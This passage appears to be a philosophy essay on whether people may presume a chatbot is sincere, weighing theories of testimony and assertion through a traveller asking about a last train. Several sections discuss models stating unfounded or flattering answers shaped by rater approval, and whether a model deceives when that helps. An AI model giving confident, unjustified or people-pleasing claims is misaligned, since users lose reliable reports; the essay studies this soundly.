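The traveller now understands the clerk to mean that the last train leaves at 23:40 and will get him home. He still has to decide whether to believe it. Understanding a speaker is not enough to justify believing them, because we understand liars too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that a speaker's bare word seems a very weak basis for belief, since speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly.

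Philosophers call anything one person tells another "testimony". Their two main views of it go back to the eighteenth century. Thomas Reid thought we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. David Hume thought we first need evidence from experience that such reports are reliable.

### Burge's default right to believe

Tyler Burge sides with Reid. In "Content Preservation" (1993), he defends his Acceptance Principle, which says that a hearer who understands a claim presented as true has a right to accept it unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge calls this right an entitlement, and a hearer can have it without being able to defend it.

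Burge thinks this principle is a priori, meaning that it follows from the nature of reason and that we could know it without studying how honest people are. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out Burge's argument in two steps. First, intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because producing it takes a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons. Second, a rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being perceives, remembers and reasons well enough to have mostly true beliefs. Graham notes that the argument would apply to a Martian or an intelligent blob as well as to a human being.

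People who have true beliefs don't always tell them to others. A clerk who lies so that he can go home early may be perfectly rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's special interests, so lying creates a "disunity among functions of reason". Even if the lie is best for the clerk, it compromises his rationality in one respect. Burge thinks we may presume that a rational person isn't compromised in this way on a particular occasion, and is therefore sincere.

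The existence of liars and fools doesn't refute the principle, because Burge requires only that believing what people say reliably leads to true beliefs in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be roughly the conditions in which people acquired the ability to understand speech, both as a species and as children. A traveller who strays into a town of liars, with no reason to suspect it, is therefore still entitled to believe what he is told, even though much of it is false.

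On this view, a reader who finds an unlabelled answer on a railway's website, without knowing that a language model wrote it, is in much the same position as the traveller among the liars, and may keep his entitlement to believe it. Once he learns that a model wrote it, he has a reason to think that conditions may not be normal. The answer could still be true, and the model could even be more reliable than the clerk, but he now needs a reason to extend to machines an entitlement he acquired by talking to people.

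### Messages from a computer

In a 1998 paper, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds", Burge argued that relying on a computer need not make mathematical knowledge empirical. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had concluded that mathematicians knew the four-colour theorem partly by experience, since they had to trust a machine. The theorem, proved in 1976, is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and mathematicians used a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. On Burge's general view of testimony, as Graham explains it, someone who knows a thing a priori can sometimes pass it on to a hearer who then knows it a priori too.

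If Burge is right, we can sometimes accept a machine's output without first studying the machine's record. But a chatbot is very different from a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians choose that program's steps because each one leads from truths to further truths, so if the program works as designed, its result is true. A language model can work as designed and still give the wrong train time, perhaps one from a novel whose author never presented it as true. The fact that a chatbot's sentence makes sense is therefore much weaker evidence that somebody's reasoning supports it.

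### Whether reason makes speakers sincere

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and agrees that people are reliably sincere. He doubts that Burge has derived either from the nature of reason.

One problem is that things often fail to do what they are for. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but hardly any do. A rabbit's alarm system may keep it alive even if most of its alarms are false. So even if reason has the function of telling other people the truth, it could do so often enough to be useful without doing so reliably.

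Graham also points out that much of what people tell us comes from what they have seen. He compares testimony to memory, which gives us true beliefs only if we stored true beliefs. Burge once held that perception is necessarily reliable in normal conditions, but had given this up by 2003. Even if reason guaranteed that the clerk says what he believes, it wouldn't guarantee that he had read the departure board correctly.

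Graham's last objection concerns sincerity directly. My reason gives me accurate beliefs about the world, whatever I would like to be true, but it does not follow that its function is also to give you accurate beliefs. Telling someone something is an action, and we choose actions by weighing practical reasons. Graham borrows a comparison from David Owens. A wife who deceives herself about her husband's affair is irrational in one way, even if she is happier for it, while a woman who naps instead of walking because she wants rest more than fresh air isn't irrational at all. Graham suggests that someone with a good reason to lie is more like the woman who naps.

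People seem to be mostly sincere because of how they live together. If so, a hearer cannot presume that an unfamiliar speaker is sincere merely because it talks sense. The hearer needs to know whether the same conditions that keep people sincere also affect that speaker.

### Fricker's case for staying alert

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) calls the view that hearers have a presumptive right to trust any speaker "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who has mastered a language knows that speakers lie and make honest mistakes. She argues that if a significant share of statements are false, it isn't rational to believe a statement merely because someone has made it.

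She thinks a hearer should instead assess whether the speaker is trustworthy about this particular statement. The statement must be sincere, and the speaker must be competent, meaning that if he were to say this sincerely, it would be true. Someone who often lies can still be trustworthy on one occasion, and his hearers may be able to tell from his tone and manner.

The traveller may take the clerk to be sincere without investigating him, provided he is alert enough to notice any signs of dishonesty and notices none. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, and afterwards he may only be able to say that he didn't like the look of the man. He may take the clerk to be competent by default only on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects he needs to know something about the speaker, and knowing that the clerk works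 at the enquiry counter helps.

Burge and Fricker therefore disagree less than her language suggests. Both let the traveller assume the clerk is sincere without positive evidence of his honesty, but Fricker requires the traveller to watch for signs of insincerity. It is uncertain how much watching helps, because people in laboratory tests have generally been poor at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether he is lying. They may do better in ordinary life, where they often know what a speaker stands to gain.

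In the master's thesis *Take My Word for It*, Dewhu (2010) argues that neither philosopher gives hearers an adequate reason to think a speaker sincere. Dewhu thinks they don't need one, because communication would be impossible unless hearers were obliged to take speakers as sincere when they have no grounds for doubt. Dewhu accepts that this obligation provides no evidence that any particular speaker is honest. It might explain why it is rude to doubt the clerk for no reason, but the traveller also needs the clerk's answer to be true so that he can catch his train.

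Fricker justifies her default by claiming that nearly all statements people make that seem sincere are sincere. She also thinks the best way to assess a speaker is to work out why he said what he did, using what we know of human psychology. Neither the claim nor the method helps much with a chatbot. The reader can't look for a nervous manner. He can look for contradictions or a station that doesn't exist, but these are signs of error and don't show whether the system is sincere. He can still rely on a track record. Fricker regards this as second best for people, because a good explanation of why someone spoke should override a pattern in his past statements. The ordinary reader has no such explanation for what a chatbot says, so a track record may be the best evidence he can get.

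### Moran and the speaker who answers for her words

On the accounts so far, sincerity matters because it connects words to beliefs, and beliefs are a guide to the facts. Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, thinks these accounts leave out what is distinctive about telling someone something. He begins with Plotinus, who imagined souls in heaven who know one another's thoughts directly and don't need speech. If words mattered only as signs of belief, reading minds would be better than conversation.

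Suppose the traveller finds the clerk's diary on a bench and reads, "Last train 23:40." He learns what the clerk believes, which is some evidence about the train. But the clerk hasn't told him anything, so the traveller has to judge for himself how reliable the entry is, and he has little reason to blame the clerk if he misses his train. When the clerk tells him the train time at the counter, the clerk accepts responsibility for the traveller's believing it, and the traveller can ask him what he meant and how he knows.

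Moran compares this to an apology. A man's face may show beyond doubt that he is sorry, and the woman he hurt may still want him to say so. The words add no information about his feelings, but by saying them he acknowledges the remorse as his own and addresses it to her.

Moran's view resembles Kauffeld's view that speakers vouch for what they say. But Kauffeld thinks the hearer relies on the speaker's wish to avoid blame, while Moran thinks the speaker's acceptance of responsibility itself helps give the hearer a reason for belief. Like Mellor, Moran ties sincerity to what a speaker thinks she believes, so a sincere speaker can still be wrong about what she actually believes. The hearer does still have someone who can explain and defend what she has said.

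Moran allows that a speaker's beliefs are sometimes irrelevant. A student in an exam can give her lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War without being convinced by it, because the examiner only wants to know whether she understood the lectures. Someone who takes a friend through a proof wants the steps themselves to convince the friend. Likewise, a reader who can check every step of a short proof from a chatbot doesn't need the chatbot to be sincere. But the traveller can't work out just by thinking when the last train leaves, so he has to rely on someone or something else.

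Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, objects that an assurance only weakly supports a belief. People often answer without considering what they are committing themselves to, so a hearer can't tell from sincere words alone how committed the speaker is to them. A simpler worry is that a confident but incompetent speaker will accept responsibility for any claim. Moran explains well why the traveller may hold the clerk to his word, but the traveller also needs the clerk to be competent before he can expect a train.

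A chatbot will usually respond to "How do you know?" with more text, and sometimes a useful link. It is defending a claim of its own only if a system without beliefs can make claims.

### The creationist teacher

Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says. Her best-known example is Stella, a teacher and devout creationist. Stella knows that the scientific evidence strongly supports evolution, but her faith prevents her from believing in it. She also thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey thinks the pupils now know this, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

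Lackey uses the example to argue against what she calls the "Belief View of Testimony", which, as Putriningrum explains, holds that a speaker who testifies transmits a belief to the hearer. If Lackey is right, the pupils depend on Stella's statements being reliable, and sincerity is only the usual way a person's statements become reliable.

A defender of the belief view can reply that Stella is passing on what other people sincerely believed. Biologists found the evidence, believed what it showed and wrote the textbooks, and the pupils learn from them through Stella. This explains Stella's case well. But Graham elsewhere describes a version in which the creationist teacher herself discovers a fossil that proves ancient humans lived nearby. She tells her pupils so because that is what the evidence shows, but she still doesn't believe it. If the pupils learn this from her, they learn something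 that nobody before them believed.

I think the best reply on behalf of sincerity is more modest.

Both teachers lack one particular belief, but their statements are reliable because they have many other beliefs, including beliefs about what the evidence supports, and they care about teaching it accurately. Lackey's argument therefore shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says, but not that a speaker with no beliefs at all could be reliable in the same way. Such a speaker would need some other source of reliability, just as a timetable is reliable because of the people who compile it.

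*Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (Hinchman 2013) gives a more everyday example. Sheila, who has a dangerous nut allergy, has split a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes the taste of nuts. He asks whether the muffin contains nuts. She tells him it doesn't, because she thinks nuts are very unlikely, though she isn't sure enough to believe for her own purposes that there are none. She has no time to explain, and "I don't know" would give him the wrong impression. Sheila, too, is reliable because she has beliefs about the muffin and about what Aaron needs to know.

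### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows what sincerity adds to a hearer's evidence. All the numbers here are invented. Let *s* be the chance that the clerk is sincere, *c* the chance that his answer is true if he is sincere, and *t* the chance that it is true if he isn't. Then:

P(true | said) = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *t*

Suppose that *s* is 0.95, *c* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.3. Of 1,000 such answers, 950 are sincere, and 855 of those are true. The other 50 are insincere, and 15 of those are true by accident, because a liar can be wrong about the trains too. Altogether 870 answers are true, so the chance that the clerk's answer is true is 0.87. (Fricker's definition of trustworthiness leaves out the 15 lucky answers, since a would-be liar who stumbles on the truth isn't trustworthy.)

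Now the traveller learns that the clerk has no motive to lie. If this raises *s* to 1, the chance that the answer is true rises to 0.90. The gain is small because 95 of the 130 false answers were honest mistakes. If the traveller had suspected the clerk at first, with *s* at 0.5, ruling out a lie would have raised the chance by 30 percentage points, from 0.60 to 0.90.

A source without beliefs has only an overall reliability, *r*, for questions of a given kind. Suppose a chatbot gives the right time for 870 out of 1,000 last trains, so *r* is 0.87. Someone then tells a traveller that the chatbot has no motive to lie. This may well be true, as it is of a timetable, but none of the 130 wrong answers was a lie, so the chance that the chatbot's answer is true remains 0.87.

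Other facts can change the traveller's estimate. He might learn that the chatbot looked up tonight's timetable before answering, and that its answers are right 97 per cent of the time when it does. He might learn that the company behind it steers passengers towards its own trains, which would be a reason to expect more errors that favour those trains. That motive is the company's, and it matters because it affects the answers.

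All this assumes that the chatbot has no beliefs. If it has beliefs and sometimes says things it doesn't believe, *s* and *c* apply to it as well, and evidence that it is saying what it believes could raise the chance that its answer is true.

### Informants and mere sources

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished two ways of getting information, and another philosopher, Miranda Fricker, developed the distinction. We can treat someone as an informant, who tells us things and whose honesty we can question. Or we can treat something as a mere source of information, like a thermometer, and ask only whether it is accurate. People can be mere sources too. Elizabeth Fricker describes a "barometer" approach, in which an observer looks for correlations between the sounds creatures make and the state of the world, without regarding the creatures as agents.

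In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that ordinary users treat chatbots as informants on most subjects. They argue with chatbots, get annoyed when the answers are evasive, and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a retraction. But the same users dismiss "I find this problem interesting" because a machine produced it. Petruzella thinks they have no principled reason for this exception, and suspects they make it because taking such statements seriously might create moral obligations. He claims only that we should assess chatbots' reports of feelings by the standards we apply to their other statements, not that chatbots have feelings or that we should believe such reports.

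His account of how people use chatbots rests on introspection, the design of the products and familiar patterns of behaviour, and he accepts that this isn't formal social science. The behaviour can also be interpreted differently. Someone may type "That's wrong, check again" because they have found that this often produces a better answer. People swear at printers without regarding them as informants. A user can likewise talk to a chatbot while treating it as a mere source that is operated through conversation.

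Even if Petruzella is right about the users, they could have a good reason for the exception. Critics of chatbots' reports about themselves often say that the systems merely repeat patterns in their training data. He replies that this objection would count equally against what chatbots say about the Battle of Hastings. But historians' writing about Hastings contains information about the battle, just as passengers' posts about the last train contain information about that train. Passengers' posts about being cold and miserable on the platform contain no information about whether a chatbot is ever miserable.

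Petruzella regards a version of this objection as the strongest against him. He replies that we accept people's reports of their own pain without tracing them to any outside evidence, and that we trust chatbots on facts mainly because we can check their answers. The second point helps his opponents. A user who has checked many train times has some idea of *r* for train times, including those he hasn't checked, but he has no comparable record for "I find this interesting". The user can therefore apply the same standard to both and rely on the chatbot only for train times.

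This also explains why people take a chatbot's statements of uncertainty more seriously than its statements about experience, a pattern that Petruzella finds "suspiciously convenient". Researchers can check whether answers marked as uncertain are wrong more often, but they have no agreed way to check whether a chatbot experiences anything. Users may welcome this distinction because it spares them a moral problem, but it would be reasonable even if it didn't.

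Petruzella's criticism is partly right. A lack of evidence that a report is true isn't evidence that it is false, so the users' standard entitles them to suspend judgement about whether a chatbot has feelings, but not to deny that it does. He is also right that people often accept a chatbot's denial of feelings while explaining away its claims to have them, although training could have produced either. Someone who dismisses "I enjoy this" as an echo of the training data cannot cite "I have no feelings" as the chatbot's own testimony. He adds that people with depersonalisation disorder sometimes report feeling like automatons though they plainly still have experiences, so even a sincere denial can be wrong.

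## Whether a speaker without beliefs can assert anything

Only an assertion can be sincere or insincere, so the traveller can presume that a chatbot's "The last train leaves at 23:40" is sincere only if the sentence is an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the surface properties by which people recognise assertions, such as the indicative mood, from the deep properties that make them assertions. A chatbot's sentences have the surface properties, but philosophers disagree about whether they have the deep ones, partly because they disagree about what the deep properties are.

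### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning, so it cannot assert anything with them. On their view, what words mean on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and language models don't have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a bat used in sports. Everyone else can see this and naturally assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. The meaning of the clerk's phrase "the last train" depends on his intentions in a similar way, since he may mean the last train of the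 night or the last one that stops in the traveller's town. He doesn't have to think about this consciously, as long as his thought about a particular train explains why he says the words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into pieces and gives each piece a number. The word "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or a cricket bat. Engineers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, and the numbers contain no indication that they stand for words.

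Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's output to the trail of an ant that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. The ant has said nothing, but a passer-by may read the trail as if a competent speaker of English had written it. They call the result "ersatz meaning". They accept that people can learn from such sentences, so a traveller who asks a chatbot when his train leaves may still learn the time. On their view, though, he would not be relying on testimony, and it would make no sense to ask whether the chatbot believed its answer.

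Other philosophers reply that someone can use a word meaningfully while knowing almost nothing about what it refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, although she had never heard of him before, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A model's words come from the same community of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. If Lucy instead decides to name her aardvark "Peano", she is no longer using the name to refer to the mathematician.

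I find their description of the models less convincing than their account of Sita. The word "bat" does start out as the same number everywhere, but the network then adjusts its representation of each word based on the words around it. The "bat" in a sentence about caves therefore comes to have a different representation from the "bat" in a sentence about cricket, and this difference affects what the model writes next. Such a state may still fall short of an intention, but that depends on what it represents and how it shapes the output, and researchers can investigate both.

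### Whether the system can mean something by them

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, grants that "It is raining" keeps its conventional meaning when a model produces it, but denies that the model can mean anything by it. He starts from an analysis, based on P. F. Strawson's work, in which a person who asserts that it is raining intends the hearer to believe this by recognising that very intention. Intending this requires the ability to think about mental states such as beliefs and intentions, which psychologists call "theory of mind", and Tiehen argues that language models lack it.

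Tiehen's argument depends on the difference between correlation and causation. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if people at the local church had prayed for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to be followed by rain. But the same correlation could exist if prayer caused rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl concludes that no system can learn about causes from correlations without some causal assumptions to begin with. Tiehen thinks that language models learn only correlations, and that theory of mind is a theory about causes, such as how beliefs and desires lead to actions. If he is right about both, models can't have a theory of mind.

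Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about these systems is controversial, and is mainly interested in what follows if it is true. One reason to doubt the claim is that the training text contains, besides correlations, reports of experiments and the conclusions people drew from them, including that prayer didn't bring the rain to Murcia. Developers also train some models by letting them act, for example by changing a line of a program and running it to check whether the error is gone. Pearl says a learner needs such interventions to tell a cause from a correlation.

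Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about six layers of mental states (what I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82 per cent for people. Tiehen replies that models may have learned how words such as "belief" and "want" go together in text, without learning how beliefs and wants affect people.

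The experiments by Zheng and colleagues on Moore's paradox offer him some support. Their twelve models mostly recognised that "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is a strange thing to assert, but accepted it much more readily when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet. With step-by-step reasoning, the worksheet context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence. So the models were sensitive to whether Robin was asserting something.

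Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she had said the paradoxical sentence. A listener who understands the sentence by thinking about the speaker should give matching answers, but the models often didn't. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which, according to their answers to the first question, Robin would never have said it, depending on the family of models. Two of the four families named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. They seem to have recalled a rule about such sentences instead of working out what Robin believed. But most of the models were fairly small, their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers, and people might be inconsistent on the same questions too.

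Even if models have no theory of mind, Tiehen's conclusion still depends on what assertion requires. Some philosophers hold that to assert something is to express a belief, whether or not the speaker intends to affect anyone else's beliefs. Tiehen accepts that his argument may not apply on this view, because a speaker could express a belief without having the concept of belief. Young children may do this. On this view, a model could assert things if it had beliefs and its sentences expressed them.

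### Whether a chatbot can cooperate

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) says that arguments about beliefs and intentions miss the main issue. Someone could accept that a chatbot has neither, call its output "quasi-assertion", and still say that it informs people as assertion does. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers seem to learn from both in the same way.

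Almotahari replies that when assertion works as it should, people learn from it because the speaker cooperates with them. A cooperative speaker has what he calls "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In his example, a man at a railway station asks a stranger who looks lost whether she needs help finding something. When she begins to explain, he interrupts to say he was just curious and wishes her luck. The man has wronged her, because he took on some responsibility for helping when he asked.

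Almotahari argues that chatbots lack this respect because we owe them none. If one person in a joint project respects the other, the other ought to return that respect, or he is "mooching". I owe you an explanation or an apology if I walk away while you are mid-sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab while it is answering. If the chatbot respected me, I would owe it respect in return, so Almotahari concludes that it does not, and that it is therefore neither a cooperative speaker nor capable of assertion.

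I think this moves too quickly from what we owe a system to how the system works. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe people this kind of respect because disrespect can hurt them, for instance by making them feel small. A system that can't feel small could still give great weight to what the traveller needs, check the timetable for him, and point out that the 23:40 doesn't stop at his station. The traveller wouldn't owe it this respect, but he would still benefit from its attention to his needs. Almotahari would say that the system informs him in a different way from a person, more like a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call. That may be right, but the traveller still wouldn't know whether the system's words match what it takes to be true.

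He also uses "assertion" in a deliberately narrow sense. He accepts that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense, though they do not cooperate in the way he describes. So a chatbot could fail his test and still make assertions in that everyday sense. He leaves open whether a chatbot could be insincere, since something might show respect without having it.

### Being answerable for what one says

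Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an entity to be capable of assertion. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They derive the second requirement from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules.

A model that has only been through pre-training fails the first requirement. Its function is to continue texts plausibly, and "The last train leaves at 23:55" can be a plausible continuation of a novel. Butlin and Viebahn think that developers may give a model's output a descriptive function by training it further for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means that sources support the output. But they conclude that such a model still fails the second requirement, so neither kind can assert.

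The idea behind the second requirement is common in work on commitment. The computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) said in a keynote talk, "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." He counts consequences as mild as annoyance. People do get annoyed with chatbots, but annoyance is a sanction only if it matters in some way to its target.

Users can mark a chatbot's answer as bad, and a developer can use such ratings to train the next version. Users can also complain during the conversation and get a different answer. But changing what a system does isn't enough to sanction it, since turning down a thermostat does that too, without punishing it. These responses would be more like sanctions if the system had lasting aims that a loss of users' trust would damage, and gave more careful answers because of this. Butlin and Viebahn's verdict on present systems may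 well be right, but it might not hold for future systems with such aims.

A dying man who tells his nurse where he hid the money is a more awkward case. Nobody will be able to punish him, yet he has obviously asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn could say that he is the kind of being people can sanction, or that his own conscience can still sanction him. Either reply makes the requirement easier to accept, but also makes it depend less on whether the speaker is actually likely to be punished.

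Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a middle category, "proto-assertion", for speech that resembles assertion but requires less of the speaker. There is some need for such a category anyway, since children don't go straight from babbling to vouching for what they say. Tiehen suggests that chatbots might be capable of proto-assertion even if they can't fully assert anything. But a chatbot could fall short in a different way from a child. A two-year-old who points at a fox and says "doggy" probably believes it is a dog, but can't defend the claim. A chatbot can write a page defending 23:40, and may not believe it at all. If we called both proto-assertion, the traveller still wouldn't know whether he can presume that the speaker is sincere.

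### Bullshit

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" that the chatbot's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of what he thinks is true to mislead people about it, a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. They object to the usual practice of calling chatbots' false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. On their view, the system produces true and false sentences in the same way, without concern for the truth.

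In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Whether it produces the hard kind depends partly on whether it has intentions.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the problem to training on human ratings, which rewards courtesy to users more than truth. In its example, a model states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. On this account, the model has made an assertion and claimed knowledge without justification. If so, the statement is also insincere, because the model doesn't believe what it asserts. The user who presumes sincerity would then be much like the traveller who trusts a clerk to be sincere when the clerk calls out any time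 that comes into his head. The traveller should drop that presumption as soon as he learns how the clerk works.

Almotahari thinks that even calling a model a bullshitter may be too charitable. Human bullshitters know that the truth ought to govern what they say, which is partly why we blame them, but he doubts that models understand this. He compares truth to winning at chess. Someone who could sort finished games into wins and losses, but had no idea that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, he argues, a system that cannot aim to get things right for the person it is talking to doesn't understand what truth is.

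The claim that language models are indifferent to the truth also needs evidence, since post-training often rewards accuracy. A model trained to look up departure times and correct any it got wrong is no longer indifferent to the truth in every sense. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that it was trained to satisfy its raters, who happened to prefer accurate answers. To decide between these descriptions, researchers need to know what the model does when its raters would prefer an inaccurate answer.

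### Role play and make-believe

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that chatbots are best understood as playing a role, as an actor does. On this view, the character makes assertions, not the system. They give the example of a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot is supposed to think of an object while the user tries to guess it. The character claims to have had an object in mind from the start, but the system need not have settled on one. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its previous replies.

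The chatbot character can then be sincere in the way that a character in a play can be. This does little for the traveller, who needs to catch a real train. Mallory (2023) suggests in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who find meaning in a chatbot's words need not be confused, because they may be engaged in make-believe. But for chatbots to be a source of knowledge, people have to be able to use claims from the make-believe in everyday life. Mallory compares this to the way we use our imagination with scientific models and measuring instruments. A traveller who imagines that a helpful clerk is answering him can still treat the answer as a reading from an instrument, and trust it as far as the instrument is accurate.

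An objection to both views is that what begins as pretence may stop being pretence. Suppose a man walks into a station, sits at the enquiry counter and pretends to be a clerk. If he does this every day for a year, answers questions from the railway's own timetable and sells valid tickets, it is hard to say what he is still pretending. A chatbot may present the same helpful character in millions of conversations, and if the character's supposed belief in 23:40 also determines when the system books the taxi, little pretence is left. In the game of twenty questions, the character's claims need not match anything in the system, but one game can't show that this is true in every case.

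These descriptions matter more when a chatbot apologises. If it writes "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong time," the traveller can check the new time against a timetable, but he can't check whether anyone is sorry. P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz argue in "Chatbot apologies" (2025) that such apologies are bullshit, because a serious apology requires a speaker capable of taking moral responsibility. Nothing can substitute for sincerity in an apology the way an accurate record can for a train time.

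Some apologies don't require regret. When a recorded voice on a station platform apologises for the 23:40 running late, nobody thinks that the recording feels regret, or that the person who recorded it knew about this train. The announcement is still more polite than silence, and it commits the railway to the view that the delay is its problem. A chatbot's "sorry" can similarly be a useful sign that it is about to revise its answer. But the apology misleads a user who has suffered a real loss and takes it as evidence that someone has acknowledged that loss.

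### Whether the theory should change

The arguments against machine assertion mostly apply theories that philosophers developed for people. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) groups them under "human-centred pragmatics". It points out that much of the discussion is about why models can't perform speech acts, or can perform only some. One might instead conclude that the theories need to change.

*Do LLMs Speak?* develops a version of this response. Leighton complains that philosophers take a requirement from one theory, such as Grice's nested intentions, and use it to exclude models by definition. Much human language doesn't meet the requirement either. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intending that anyone recognise her intention, and the meaning of "I hereby sentence you" doesn't depend mainly on the judge's private thoughts.

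Leighton therefore starts from what speakers do with language. People can draw inferences from a chatbot's sentences, challenge them and get corrections, and he thinks this is enough to make the chatbot a participant in linguistic practice. He distinguishes responding to the norms of that practice from owning them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts and repairs what it has said when someone objects. It owns them only if it treats its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. Leighton thinks models respond to the norms but do not own them.

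Starting from how readers use a sentence seems a sensible way to describe what chatbots can do. It can explain why chatbots are useful, but it gives readers no basis for presuming that they are sincere. In one of his examples, someone absent-mindedly scribbles a note that reads "It's raining", and a passer-by sees it and takes an umbrella. The note is useful to the passer-by, but if he knew how it came to be written, he could not presume that anyone had meant to tell him the truth.

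### What each basis would require of a model

The reasons for presuming that people are sincere don't all depend on the same theory of assertion, so some could apply to a language model even if others can't.

| Basis | What would have to be true of a model | What researchers could test | What depends on definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | It has fairly stable states that represent things as true, and its statements match them by default. | Whether it has such states, and how often its statements match them. | Whether those states count as beliefs. |
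| Quasi-contract | It shares an aim with the user, keeps to it, does not abandon it without notice, and is under an obligation not to. | Whether it keeps to the user's aim when something else in the conversation pulls it away. | Whether something that nobody can wrong can be party to a contract. |
| Rational interest | It has goals that honest conversation serves, and a lie would not serve them better on this occasion. | Whether it pursues the same goals in different settings, and whether it deceives when that would help. | Whether goals that come from training are interests of its own. |
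| Convention | It tries to be truthful in English because it expects readers to trust English sentences, and has reason to meet that expectation. | Whether its choice of words depends on how it predicts readers will take them. | Whether it can belong to a community of speakers. |
| Risk of resentment | It has a commitment to say what it believes, would face blame or regret for breaking it, and keeps it for that reason. | Whether the prospect of criticism makes its statements more truthful. | Whether criticism of a model is blame, or only feedback. |
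| Assurance | It can take responsibility for the user's believing it, and answer for the claim afterwards. | Whether it stands by its claims, explains them consistently, and withdraws them for good reasons. | Whether anything other than a person can take responsibility. |

Definitions of assertion matter more to philosophers than to a traveller asking a chatbot about train times. If only a person can make a contract, then a chatbot can't make one, whatever experiments show. But the traveller can't learn from such a definition whether the chatbot's statements match what it represents as true.

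Of the reasons to presume that a speaker is sincere, habit is the easiest to apply to a language model, because it concerns how the speaker behaves and doesn't require that the speaker can be wronged or blamed. Grice says that people learn to tell the truth in childhood, which a model hasn't done. But childhood matters to his argument only as an explanation of how the habit arose, and post-training could explain this instead.

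Developers in effect penalise bad answers during post-training, but this does not replace the fear of blame. A clerk who worries about complaints is thinking about what will happen if he lies to this traveller. The penalties in training came before the traveller asked his question, and they affect the answer only through the dispositions they left behind. Training is therefore more like an upbringing than a threat. An upbringing can work well, but it teaches whatever the parents actually reward. If raters reward answers because they sound right, the model may learn to give answers that sound right even when they are false.

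Even if a language model had a perfect habit of making true statements, that habit would support a presumption of sincerity only if it involved beliefs. Without beliefs, the model could be reliable in the way an accurate timetable is, but it could not be sincere.

### Whether the developer could vouch instead

A person can sometimes assert something through someone or something else. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions" on their behalf. If a station manager asks a chatbot to draft a notice about the last train, reads it and pins it up, the assertion is hers, whether or not the chatbot believed anything. She can be sincere about it, and travellers can blame her if it is wrong.

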